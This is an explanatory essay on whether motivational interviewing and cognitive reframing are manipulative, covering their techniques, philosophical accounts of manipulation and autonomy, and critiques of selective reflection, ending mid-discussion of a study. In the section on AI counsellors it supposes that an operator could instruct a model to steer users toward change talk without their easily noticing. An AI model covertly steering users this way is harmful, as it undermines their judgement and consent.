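# Are Motivational Interviewing and Cognitive Reframing by AI Therapy Tools Manipulative?

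## How the two techniques work

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a style of counselling that strengthens a person's motivation for a particular change by drawing out their own reasons for making it. It began as a treatment for problem drinking and has since spread to smoking, exercise, diabetes care and probation. In cognitive restructuring, also called cognitive reframing, a therapist helps a client examine a distressing thought and replace it with one the client finds more accurate or more useful. The technique is part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a common treatment for depression and anxiety.

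Neither technique is neutral, because the counsellor hopes the client will leave the conversation wanting something a little more or believing something a little less. Software now conducts such conversations too. Whether this is manipulative depends a good deal on whether the influence works through the client's own judgement or bypasses it. That is hard to settle without knowing what the counsellor does, down to which sentences they repeat.

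### Motivational interviewing

William R. Miller, an American psychologist, worked the method out in the early 1980s, largely by accident. Miller (2023), in *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, recalls that his graduate training was behavioural except for one course on how to talk with clients, whose teacher came out of the school of Carl Rogers. Rogers had founded client-centred counselling, in which the counsellor listens, reflects back what the client seems to mean and leaves the client to find a way forward. When Miller later compared several behaviour therapies for drinkers, the therapies did equally well but the therapists did not: ratings of their empathy accounted for two-thirds of the variance in their clients' drinking. (The trial had nine therapists, so the exact figure deserves little weight.)

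In 1982 Miller spent a sabbatical at a clinic near Bergen, Norway, where the staff played their most difficult clients and watched him respond. They often interrupted to ask why he had chosen a particular question, or why he had repeated one part of what the client said rather than another. Miller realised that he had been following rules without knowing it, and he wrote them down. *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers*, published in 1983, describes making drinkers vividly aware of how their behaviour conflicts with its consequences, to produce cognitive dissonance (the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict), and then directing that discomfort toward change.

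The rules contradicted the addiction treatment of the time, which Miller and Rollnick (2013) describe in *Conversations about Change* as often confrontational and even demeaning in the United States. Stephen Rollnick, Miller's co-author since 1991, had worked as a young man in a centre where the staff thought their job was to make drinkers face their denial. Miller came to suspect that counsellors were producing much of the denial themselves. Most people who need to change are ambivalent, meaning they have reasons for and against changing and haven't decided between them. If a counsellor argues for one side, an ambivalent person tends to argue for the other and then to believe it, since people form their opinions partly by hearing themselves talk. So Miller had the client make the case for change instead. Miller and Rollnick remark that any successful salesperson knows this, a more awkward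 comparison than they seem to intend.

MI has its own names for the two sides of the argument. *Change talk* is what a client says in favour of the change, and *sustain talk* is what a client says in favour of staying as they are. The change itself, such as drinking less, is the *target behaviour*. Both kinds of talk often turn up in one sentence, as when someone says that they need to lose weight for their health but just love to eat. Lundahl and Burke (2025), in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems*, list seven kinds of change talk. From a drinker these might be:

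- desire: "I'd like to cut down"
- ability: "I could manage without it in the week"
- reasons: "I'd sleep better"
- need: "I have to do something about this"
- commitment: "I'm going to stop on weeknights"
- activation: "I'm willing to try"
- taking steps: "I didn't buy any on Friday"

The last three suggest that the person is moving from thinking about the change to making it. Sustain talk comes in the same forms. Miller reports that clients who voice more of it are less likely to change, and that it tends to be a better predictor than change talk.

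Miller and Rollnick's *The Mind and Heart When Helping* (2023) now defines MI as a style of conversation about change and growth, meant to make a person's own motivation and commitment stronger. MI has four tasks, and the latest edition of Miller and Rollnick's textbook, *Motivational Interviewing*, pairs each with a question. Engaging ("Can we walk together?") means building a relationship in which the client feels heard. University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a handout for practitioners, advises the counsellor to resist looking for solutions during this task. In focusing ("Where are we going?"), the two agree on goals, preferably one at a time. Evoking ("Why would you go there?") is the task most particular to MI, because the counsellor draws out change talk. Planning ("How will you get there?") begins once the client wants to change, and the client's own ideas come first. The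 counsellor may have to return to earlier tasks. Evoking is the wrong task for people who have already decided to change, and some trials suggest that it slows them down.

Four skills serve all of these tasks. Counsellors remember them by the initials OARS.

*Open questions* invite more than a yes or no. An MI counsellor often asks one that the client would naturally answer with change talk, such as "How do you think drinking less would benefit you?"

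*Affirmations* point to something the client has done well or to a lasting strength.

*Reflections* repeat or interpret what the client has said, as statements rather than questions. A simple reflection stays close to the client's words, while a complex one guesses at an unstated meaning or feeling. For example, if a client on a court-ordered programme says he isn't sure he can do what the court is asking, a complex reflection might be that he feels overwhelmed. Lundahl and Burke recommend using more reflections than questions, and they find that clients will usually correct a wrong guess.

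*Summaries* combine several reflections. The counsellor chooses what to include, and typically starts with the sustain talk and ends with the change talk.

In *selective reflection*, the counsellor chooses which of the client's statements to repeat, develop or summarise so that the conversation moves toward change. Most of the debate about whether MI is manipulative concerns this practice. MI counsellors can also give advice, but they first ask what the client already knows, then ask permission to add something, and afterwards ask what the client makes of it.

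Miller and Rollnick insist that none of these skills is MI on its own. Miller recalls that trainees in their early workshops used the techniques as if to trick people into changing, and the two decided that their teaching had left something out. They call the missing part the *spirit* of MI, and it now has four elements. Partnership means treating the client as the expert on their own life. Acceptance means not judging or shaming, though it does not require agreement. Compassion puts the client's interests first, and empowerment assumes that the client already has much of what they need to change and has the right to decide about it. Respect and technique are hard to separate here because, as Miller and Rollnick note, telling people that they are free to choose often makes them less defensive and can help them change.

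Miller and Rollnick later added compassion to the spirit of MI because people can use some of the same techniques for their own ends. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (2009), they had already called it unethical to use MI to sell a product or to get someone's consent to take part in research. This safeguard is also a concession, since the warning would presumably be unnecessary if the skills had no effect when used by people who lack that spirit.

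Much of MI's spirit comes from Rogers, but its sense of direction does not. Clients say far more than a counsellor can reflect, and the only common guidance in Rogerian counselling on what to pick out was to favour feelings. MI counsellors deliberately pick out change talk and try to increase it over the session. Miller and Rollnick say that this selective response was "anathema" to Rogers, but they also mention findings published in 1966 by his student Truax, which suggest that Rogers did it in his own sessions. If Truax was right, any counsellor who has to choose what to repeat will steer a little, whatever their theory, and MI counsellors differ mainly in steering on purpose and toward a behaviour they could name. Miller and Rollnick liken the role to that of a hired guide, who knows the country but leaves the destination to the traveller. When the counsellor should not influence a choice,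 they recommend giving equal time to the pros and cons of each option.

Miller and Rollnick count more than 2,000 controlled trials involving MI. Miller estimates that between two-thirds and three-quarters of trials show a significant benefit, with small to medium effects on average. Most trials now test MI as one part of a larger treatment. *What is motivational interviewing?*, an NHS explainer from Tavistock and Portman, therefore goes too far in presenting all the trials as evidence that MI works. Results also vary with the counsellor's skill, which raters can score from recordings on scales such as the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI).

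### One client, three replies

Joan, an invented client, is fifty and drinks most of a bottle of wine on weekday evenings. Her doctor has told her to cut down and sent her to a counsellor, who asks what she thinks of the advice. "I should drink less, I know that," Joan says. "But wine is my only way to relax." Her first sentence is change talk and her second is sustain talk. The counsellor has to reply, and cannot reflect everything she said with equal weight.

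One possible reply, "Nothing else lets you relax the way wine does," reflects the sustain talk. Joan will probably agree and go on to describe her evenings. A Rogerian might well choose this reply because it reflects what Joan feels. An MI counsellor might use it early on to show Joan that they understand her, but would not want to dwell on the sustain talk.

Or the counsellor could say, "Wine helps you relax, and you also think you should be drinking less." This is a double-sided reflection, which includes both sides of Joan's view. Lundahl and Burke advise putting the side that favours change second, because the client may pick up on whatever came last, though they offer this as clinical wisdom and invite counsellors to try it for themselves. If the halves were swapped, Joan would be more likely to keep talking about relaxing. Since one half has to come last, even a reply that includes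 both sides slightly favours one of them.

The third reply is "You think you should be drinking less." It reflects only the change talk, and Lundahl and Burke call this a directional reflection. Joan may well answer with her reasons, perhaps that she wakes at three in the morning, or that she snapped at her daughter on Tuesday and had forgotten it by Wednesday. The counsellor can then reflect those reasons, and Joan will hear the case for drinking less build up in her own words, without anyone arguing for it. The reply contains nothing false, but it leaves out what Joan said about relaxing, which stays out of the conversation unless she brings it back. Lundahl and Burke expect counsellors to lean this way when a client's health is clearly at stake, and the experiments that Miller cites indicate that such choices shift what clients go on to say.

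### Cognitive restructuring

A cognitive therapist would be more interested in the sentence that the third reply left out, "Wine is my only way to relax," because it is a belief that could be wrong. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s on the idea that such beliefs do a good deal of damage. As Lundahl and Burke summarize the theory, faulty thinking and rigid beliefs lead to unhelpful emotions and actions, so a person who can identify and modify the thinking should feel and act better. The therapist and client usually do this on a worksheet called a *thought record*, and with Joan it might go as follows.

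1. **The automatic thought.** An automatic thought is one that comes unbidden in a particular situation, often so fast that the person notices only the feeling. The therapist asks Joan to go back to a real evening. On Tuesday at seven she stood in the kitchen, tense, and what went through her head was "I can't relax without a drink." She has to put it as a claim, because nobody can check a mood against the facts.

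2. **Strength of belief.** Joan rates how far she believed the thought at that moment, from 0 to 100. She says 90.

3. **Evidence for and against.** For the thought, she has relaxed with wine on most evenings for years, and the two evenings last month when she went without were miserable. Against it, she relaxed on a walking holiday with her sister, where she hardly drank, and on Sundays she nods off over the radio with a cup of tea. Then there is the waking at three. The therapist gets at all this by *Socratic questioning*, which means asking questions that lead the client to test a belief instead of telling her that it is wrong. ("Was there any evening this year when you relaxed without it?")

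4. **The alternative thought.** Joan writes a sentence that fits both columns, the *reframe*: "Wine is the quickest way I know to relax, but other things have worked when I gave them time."

5. **The new rating.** She goes back to the original thought and rates it again. This time she says 50.

Most therapists would be pleased with a fall from 90 to 50, because the aim is to weaken the belief enough that Joan can act differently. The therapist may suggest that she test the new thought on Thursday by taking a walk and a bath and noting how tense she is before and after.

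Miller and Rollnick distinguish cognitive reframing sharply from their own method. They say cognitive behavioural therapists give clients something they lack, such as a skill or a more rational belief, while an MI counsellor draws out what is already there. Joan's case doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because all the evidence on her worksheet came from her and the therapist supplied only the questions. But the therapist chose those questions, just as an MI counsellor chooses which reflections to offer, and a therapist who presses harder for evidence against a thought than for evidence supporting it will get a different second rating. The methods differ more clearly in what the client can see. Joan can see both columns of the worksheet and object if one looks incomplete, but she has no such record of the remarks an MI counsellor decided not to repeat.

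Many therapists would use both techniques with Joan. MI is now most often used alongside other treatments, including CBT, and Lundahl and Burke compare it to the mortar between bricks. A counsellor might use MI until Joan wants to drink less, then use the worksheet when her belief about relaxing gets in the way.

### AI counsellors in use

Computer programs used MI well before chatbots did. In the 1980s Miller's group in New Mexico began offering a free "drinker's check-up". People who wondered about their drinking took a set of tests, and a counsellor then gave them the results in the MI style. Miller reports that a computer version of the check-up was also effective, citing a 2005 trial. An *AI counsellor*, in the broad sense, is any program that conducts counselling or coaching conversations. Three kinds are in use at the end of 2026, and they differ in who decides how the program replies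 to Joan's two sentences.

In a scripted program, people write the replies in advance, and the software selects among them by fixed rules or by sorting the user's message into a category. Wysa, an app that guides users through CBT exercises, has largely worked this way. In such a program, someone on the staff chose among the three replies before Joan opened the app, and everyone whose message falls into the same category gets the same reply. A clinician can read the whole script and object to it.

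The second kind is a dedicated product built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to compose replies word by word. One example is Ash, which the company Slingshot AI launched in 2025 for mental-health support. Nobody wrote the particular reply that Joan gets, but the company, as *operator* (the company or institution that deploys the counsellor and sets its aims), trains and instructs the model in ways that make some kinds of reply more likely than others. It could instruct the model to favour change talk in every conversation about alcohol, and Joan could not easily find out.

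General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are the third kind. People use them for code, homework and recipes, but also tell them about their marriages and their drinking. Joan might mention her drinking while asking for a recipe that uses up leftover wine. She has not come for counselling, and she and the assistant have not agreed on a target behaviour. The assistant may pick up on her wish to cut down, sympathise about the wine, or give her a list of ten ways to relax. Its response depends on the model's general training, any instructions the operator has added and how she phrased her message.

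## What makes an influence manipulative

Manipulation is influence, usually wrongful, that is neither force nor honest persuasion. Few people would dispute this definition, but it covers a lot of everyday behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics a person might try after honest argument has failed, including exaggeration, nagging, sulking and making the other person doubt her own judgement. Some of these tactics mislead people and others wear them down, and it isn't obvious what the two kinds have in common.

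Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake. Several came to it through medical ethics, where the usual view is that consent doesn't count if a doctor manipulated the patient into giving it. Applying that view requires a way to tell when a doctor has manipulated a patient. Interest grew with the debate over *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented to steer people toward a better option without forbidding the others, and again with worries about online platforms.

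The main accounts disagree even about everyday cases, such as these two invented ones.

Nina is looking for a flat. Her friend Dev, who would like her to live nearby, tells her about one on his street. He accurately describes the light, the rent and the bakery downstairs, but doesn't mention the goods trains that pass the bedroom until two in the morning, though he knows she sleeps badly.

Owen sees a florist's poster the week before Mother's Day that reads, "She'll say she doesn't mind." He phones his mother every Sunday and has never missed her birthday, and he knows the florist is trying to guilt him into buying flowers. He feels guilty anyway and orders a bouquet.

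### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden, in this sense, when the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. An influence that someone tries but fails to hide is only attempted manipulation.

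Dev probably manipulates Nina on this account. She takes what he says as a fair description and has no way to notice what he leaves out. If she knew that he talks up anything he wants his friends to do, she would discount his praise, and what he left out would mislead her much less. The florist doesn't manipulate Owen, because its name is on the poster and he knows why he feels guilty.

Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks that cases like Owen's show the definition is wrong. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may see what he is doing. A defender of the hidden-influence account can reply that Mike gave her a bad reason openly and that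 the decision to act on it was still hers. This reply is consistent, but it means that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure don't count as manipulation, though many people would name them first as examples.

Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt trips. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would then be manipulative only if the buyer didn't notice, even though the salesman did the same thing either way. Klenk worries that this view puts some of the blame on victims and makes educating the public look like a complete remedy. Redefining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would resolve the salesman case but not Mike's.

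An influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. A nurse who assists at an operation, for example, affects the patient without the patient noticing. Hiddenness is therefore better treated as evidence of manipulation than as its definition. Klenk grants that the definition has one strength, which is that it clearly separates manipulation from coercion, since people who give in to a threat know what moved them.

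### Bypassing or subverting reason

To *bypass* someone's judgement is to change what they think or do without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. The stock example is subliminal advertising as people (probably wrongly) imagine it, where a message flashes past too quickly to read but makes the audience want a Coke. If bypassing has to be that complete, it almost never happens. Nina's and Owen's cases wouldn't qualify, because Nina weighs up the rent and the light, and Owen could have walked on. None of the encyclopedia's ten tactics would qualify either.

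Most versions are therefore looser. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." Martin Wilkinson, whose work on nudging has since supplied critics of MI with an argument, also counts influence that subverts reason without entirely bypassing it. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who introduced nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, treats manipulation as a matter of degree. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Applying this definition depends mostly on what counts as sufficient. Nina reflects at length, but on facts that Dev picked out for her, while Owen reflects for perhaps four seconds.

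The usual counterexamples to the looser versions of the account are harmless influences that give people little or nothing to reason about. A photograph of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new. People dress up for job interviews, although a good suit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like. Even the Golden Rule works partly by making people imagine how something would feel. One could answer that feelings are part of reasoning, but then the account no longer gives a way to tell manipulative appeals to feeling from those that aren't.

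Framing is a harder case. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90 percent of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10 percent die. The surgeon has to choose one wording or at least put one figure first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the wording deliberately can't be manipulative, because no neutral wording exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into somebody, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The example shows that the lack of a neutral option isn't a sufficient excuse. It doesn't show that every deliberate choice of wording is wrong, because the man clearly harms his rival, while a surgeon who mentions survival first may not harm anyone.

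Some philosophers now think that "bypassing" was always the wrong idea, because manipulators often need their targets to reason. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. This describes Dev well, since his plan works only if Nina thinks sensibly about what he has told her. The weakness of Renzo's approach is that "reasons" can mean several things, including what is good for Nina, what she wants and what her evidence supports. An influence might help her respond to one of these while making it harder for her to respond to another.

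### Trickery

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. On his account, a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it gives too much weight to something less important. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

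It easily covers the case of the flat. Dev doesn't tell Nina anything false, but he wants her to decide as though the nights there were quiet, and he knows that they aren't. Suppose instead that Dev sleeps through the trains and sincerely thinks Nina would get used to them within a week. Noggle's 1996 version depends on what the influencer considers faulty, so in this case Dev isn't manipulating her. For other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, what matters is what is in fact faulty, so the trains count whatever Dev thinks. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her example of Mike is a problem for Noggle's version, because Mike sincerely believes that Janice *ought* to feel guilty.

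The florist's poster made Owen feel guiltier than he should, so he seems to have been tricked. The same poster might make someone who hadn't spoken to his mother since January feel exactly as guilty as he should. It's hard to say whether the florist was trying to trick anyone, since it may have no opinion about what its customers owe their mothers.

Nagging is the standard counterexample to the trickery account. A teenager who keeps asking for a new phone isn't trying to make his parents believe anything false, and if they give in, they may understand the situation accurately. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle widens the account to cover such cases. He now defines manipulation as influencing people by inducing a *mistake*, which can include acting against their own better judgement, as worn-down parents do. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works this way. The parents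 might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, in which case it is hard to identify a mistake.

### Pressure short of coercion

Other accounts focus on pressure, such as nagging. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea. He could still refuse, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward and difficult, and he wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Persuasion puts no pressure on people, and coercion puts on so much that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. Faden and her co-authors call the doctor's influence manipulation because it falls between the two.

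On this account, we should look for a downside to refusing that the influencer has added. Dev adds none, and Nina can turn the flat down without hurting his feelings. The florist adds a small one, since Owen will feel bad if he walks past. But Owen can get rid of the feeling by thinking about last Sunday's phone call, and the florist will never know whether he bought anything.

The pressure account fails as a complete definition because it misses the kind of case that the trickery account handles best. Iago ruins Othello by misleading him, without needing to pressure him. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers far more cases than either idea alone, but it doesn't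 explain why deception and playing on a weakness should both count as manipulation.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own account concerns how the influencer chose the method. It has two conditions. The manipulator uses some method to get someone to do, think or feel a certain thing, and disregards whether the method will *reveal* to that person any reasons they have to do so. A manipulator may believe, even correctly, that such reasons exist, but would have used the same method even if it revealed them to no one. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this indifference, because the earlier term, "carelessness", made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

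If the florist's agency tested six slogans and kept the one that sold the most flowers, then it set out to manipulate Owen, even if it signed the poster openly. This seems to explain what is unpleasant about such posters better than the hidden-influence account does.

Dev's case is harder for Klenk's definition. Everything Dev mentions is a real reason to take the flat. If he would have said whatever worked, true or not, he is indifferent and counts as a manipulator. But if he took care to choose genuine advantages because he wanted Nina to see them, he doesn't meet Klenk's second condition, which covers only reasons *for* what the influencer wants. The definition therefore excludes a one-sided advocate who uses only good arguments, even if Nina sleeps badly for a year because Dev didn't mention the trains.

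Critics can also object that the account is too broad. Parents often use whatever method will get a small child to put on a coat, without considering whether it reveals reasons to the child, and Klenk accepts that this is manipulation. He also allows that coercion might be a kind of manipulation. He can accept both results because his use of the word doesn't imply wrongdoing.

The florist is therefore manipulative on Klenk's account but not on the hidden-influence account, while the opposite is true of a careful Dev. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will fit every case. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) says that the field lacks a broad theory and offers one with no sharp boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory treats an influence as more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases, for instance by playing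 on someone's vulnerabilities or departing from what people would expect in the situation. Barnhill suggests that for many purposes it is enough to identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem.

### A description or a verdict?

Calling something manipulative is usually a criticism. If wrongness were part of the definition, as it is when "murder" means wrongful killing, nobody could ask whether a manipulative act was justified. Few philosophers define manipulation this way. Allen Wood argues that a word like "manipulation" is more useful if it refers to facts about what someone did, which can then be reasons for condemning it. Otherwise the accuser has to decide that the act was wrong before knowing whether the word applies.

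Two people can therefore agree that Dev manipulated Nina and disagree about whether he did anything wrong. Hardly anyone thinks that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, since an interrogator might use it to find a bomb. A more common view is that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed (philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong). On this view, the interrogator does the right thing but should have used an honest method if one would have worked as well. Marcia Baron holds that in some settings even this objection doesn't apply. For example, a football player who feints has nothing to apologize for. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, partly because he counts as manipulation many of the small, tactful things people do to put others at ease when they are nervous.

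Showing that the flat was good for Nina would give Dev only a partial defence. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably forgive the friend but still think it better if he had found an honest way to do it. Renzo's explanation is that the friend has made her happiness his own aim without leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. So benefit can help to justify manipulation, but on most accounts the influence is still manipulative. Barnhill's definition is a partial exception, because it covers only influence that makes people fall short in ways that are typically against their own interests, or probably are in the circumstances.

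The relationship matters too. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms on which two people deal with each other. Nina trusted Dev's description of the flat because he was a friend. If an estate agent had given her the same description, she would have gone to look for the railway line herself.

Another question is how much the influencer has to intend. Baron thinks it is enough that they want a result and are reckless about how they get it, even if they don't realise this about themselves. Software, however, may not intend anything at all.

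### Three senses of autonomy

The most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it damages autonomy, which means governing one's choices by values and reasons one accepts as one's own. Susser and colleagues regard this as a deeper harm than any money the person loses. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous. Such disagreements are hard to judge because "autonomy" has at least three meanings, and people arguing about therapy tend to switch between them.

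One is *endorsement on reflection*. A choice is autonomous in this sense if the person would stand by it after thinking over both the choice and how she came to make it. Nina would probably not stand by hers once she learned about the trains and about Dev's silence. Owen might well stand by his, because his mother does like flowers. Sarah Buss doubts that this sense of autonomy explains much of what is wrong with manipulation. She points out that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets, and that a reflective person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a fair amount of it.

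*Relational autonomy* is about what a person needs in order to make choices at all, more than about any single choice. On this view, people can govern their own lives only if they have some respect for their own judgement, which depends heavily on how others treat them and on their place in society. If Dev had spent a year telling Nina that she was hopeless with practical matters, she might take his advice without a second thought and sincerely endorse it afterwards. Her endorsement would then be poor evidence that she was governing herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that gaslighting, in which one person makes another doubt her own judgement, may leave the victim easier to manipulate the next time. It adds that people who have little power or are desperate for money or company are probably more vulnerable to begin with.

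Psychologists usually use "autonomy" in another sense, *felt volition*, which comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation often used to explain MI. *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how with autonomy support* (Resnicow and McMaster, 2012) describes autonomy in this theory as the need to feel that one's actions are voluntary rather than controlled. The theory arranges motives along a scale. The most controlled are rewards, punishments and pressure from other people, followed by pressure that people put on themselves through guilt or shame. Further along, a person acts because the change matters to her, then because it fits her other values, and finally because she enjoys it. Where the motive first came from may matter less, since a doctor's advice can become the patient's own reason, provided that the doctor doesn't judge or try to control the patient and leaves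 open the option of not changing.

Researchers can measure these motives, which makes felt volition attractive for studies of counselling. But a high score is weak evidence that nobody has manipulated the person, because felt volition is better at detecting pressure than a well-hidden trick. Dev's omission worked, so Nina feels entirely free when she signs the lease. Owen's score would be low because he buys his flowers out of guilt, although he knows everything that is going on and may later be glad he bought them.

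### Test questions

Following Barnhill's advice, one can ask a question from each account about any influence without first deciding which account is right. The first five questions below concern whether an influence has the features that prompt a charge of manipulation, and the last two concern how serious the charge is.

1. **Hiddenness:** Could the person easily find out what is influencing them, and toward what?
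2. **Bypassing:** Does the influence give them something to weigh, or does it work whether or not they weigh anything?
3. **Trickery:** Is it likely to leave them with a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a lopsided sense of what matters, and does the influencer know this?
4. **Pressure:** What does it cost them to refuse, and did the influencer add that cost?
5. **Indifference:** Would the influencer have used the same method even if it showed them no good reason?
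6. **Endorsement:** If they learned exactly how the influence worked, would they still accept the result, and are they in a position to object if they wouldn't?
7. **Relationship:** Is this the kind of influence they could reasonably expect from someone in that role?

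## Does selective reflection bypass the client's judgement?

In *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention* (1994), Miller, who had first described MI eleven years earlier, addressed the charge that it is manipulative. He noticed that the charge both describes MI and criticises it, and he tried to work out what it describes. It could mean that MI changes behaviour effectively, that it changes people who did not ask to change, or that it may work through processes that are not immediately apparent.

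Selective reflection may bypass the client's judgement because part of the process is hidden from her. Joan has no record of the remarks her counsellor passed over, so the counsellor's choices about what to reflect may affect her decision without giving her anything to weigh. Effectiveness alone can't be the problem, since honest advice also changes behaviour when it works. Whether the client asked to change is a separate question about consent, which would arise even if she could see every step of the method.

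Seager, one of two psychologists who published comments on Miller's paper, found his defence persuasive in *Healing Psychology's Own Motivational Conflicts* (1995) and saw the dispute as a continuation of the long conflict between behaviourism and psychoanalysis. In *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*, Miller (1995) replied that it is difficult to judge a method apart from the goals and settings of its use. He added that a clearer understanding of how MI works might better inform the discussion. Later critics based their case on this uncertainty about how MI works.

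### The distorted-deliberation argument

The legal scholar Isra Black and two co-authors developed the most careful version of the charge in two papers. *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent* (Black and Forsberg, 2014) is about using MI with families deciding whether to donate a dead relative's organs. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* (Black and Helgason, 2018) is about using it with dying patients who haven't told their families how ill they are. Relatives who find out late often suffer for it. In a Swedish study of 379 women whose husbands had died of prostate cancer, those who had less than a day's warning of the death had more anxiety-related illness two to four years later. A counsellor might therefore use MI to encourage patients to tell their families.

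A patient may have reasons on both sides. He may want his family to have time to prepare, and want their support while he is dying. But he may also want to keep up hope or spare them distress, or he may not have spoken to his son for ten years. The argument against using MI with him has four steps:

1. MI counsellors draw out and reinforce one side of a client's ambivalence.
2. Reinforcing *any* of a client's remarks may influence behaviour, whether or not the remark expresses something the client deeply values.
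3. Reinforcing one side plays down the reasons on the other, some of which may be good ones.
4. MI may therefore keep a client from deliberating adequately, and so subvert their decision-making, which is manipulation by Wilkinson's definition.

Nobody disputes that MI favours one side, least of all Miller and Rollnick.

The important claim is that reinforcement works on any remark. If it worked only on remarks that expressed a client's deepest values, selective reflection would be a way of finding those values and bringing them into the conversation. But suppose Joan says, mostly out of politeness, that her sister would be pleased if she drank less. If the counsellor can make this remark matter more to her just by repeating it and asking her to go on, the method can influence her without appealing to anything she cares much about.

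Reinforcing the client's reasons on one side also doesn't necessarily play down her reasons on the other. She doesn't forget a reason just because the counsellor doesn't mention it. The omission harms her deliberation only if it leads her to give that reason less weight than she should, and whether it does depends on how her attention and memory work.

In *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, Black and Forsberg (2020) conclude that nobody can be confident that MI is never problematically manipulative, and that counsellors should accept this risk and openly discuss when the benefits justify it. They don't claim that MI usually manipulates people, and they think it may still be ethically better than the alternatives, including leaving practitioners to do as they please.

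### A summary of three and one

An invented case shows how the distortion would work. Ruth is sixty-one, and her doctor wants her to join an exercise class on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. She has three reasons to go. Her blood pressure would come down, she would have some company, and she wants to be able to run about with her grandchildren. She also has three reasons not to go. Her knee hurts the day after exercise, the class costs more than she likes to spend, and those are the evenings when her husband is home. All six reasons matter to her equally.

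After half an hour the counsellor sums up. "Your knee is sore the day after. And you'd like your blood pressure to come down, you miss having company, and you want to keep up with the grandchildren." Ruth said all of these things, but the summary gives three reasons for going and one against, and it ends with the grandchildren.

Suppose each of Ruth's reasons has a weight of 1, so that she began with 3 for going and 3 against. If the two reasons that the counsellor left out lose a tenth of their weight in her mind, the case for going is still 3 but the case against falls to 2.8, and she signs up. If her knee had mattered twice as much to her as any other reason, the case against would have started at 4 and fallen to 3.8, and she would have stayed at home.

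So a small distortion will change the decisions only of people who are close to evenly divided. Everyone else will decide as they would have anyway, even though their summaries were just as lopsided. This is awkward for MI because counsellors use it mainly with ambivalent people, some of whom will be close to evenly divided.

Ruth can object. One purpose of a summary in MI is to let the client add what is missing, and she might say, "And I'd hardly see Alan." That would bring the omitted reason back into the conversation with all or nearly all of its weight. She is less likely to say this if she is tired, or if she assumes the counsellor left Alan out because he isn't relevant to her health.

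### What reinforcement does to clients' talk and behaviour

For reinforcement to change what clients do, the counsellor's choices must change what clients say, and what clients say must change what they do afterwards.

*Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010) is the best test of whether counsellors change what clients say. Counsellors talked with clients about their drinking and switched styles every twelve minutes. They first tried to evoke change talk, then carried out a functional analysis, a more neutral examination of the client's drinking, and then repeated both. Change talk reliably rose when the counsellors tried to evoke it and fell when they stopped. Because the same clients went through both styles, the difference can't be due to some clients being more motivated than others. But some of the fall may only reflect a change of subject, since people asked when and where they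 drink will mostly answer that question. The experiment also compared only what clients said during the session, not what they drank afterwards.

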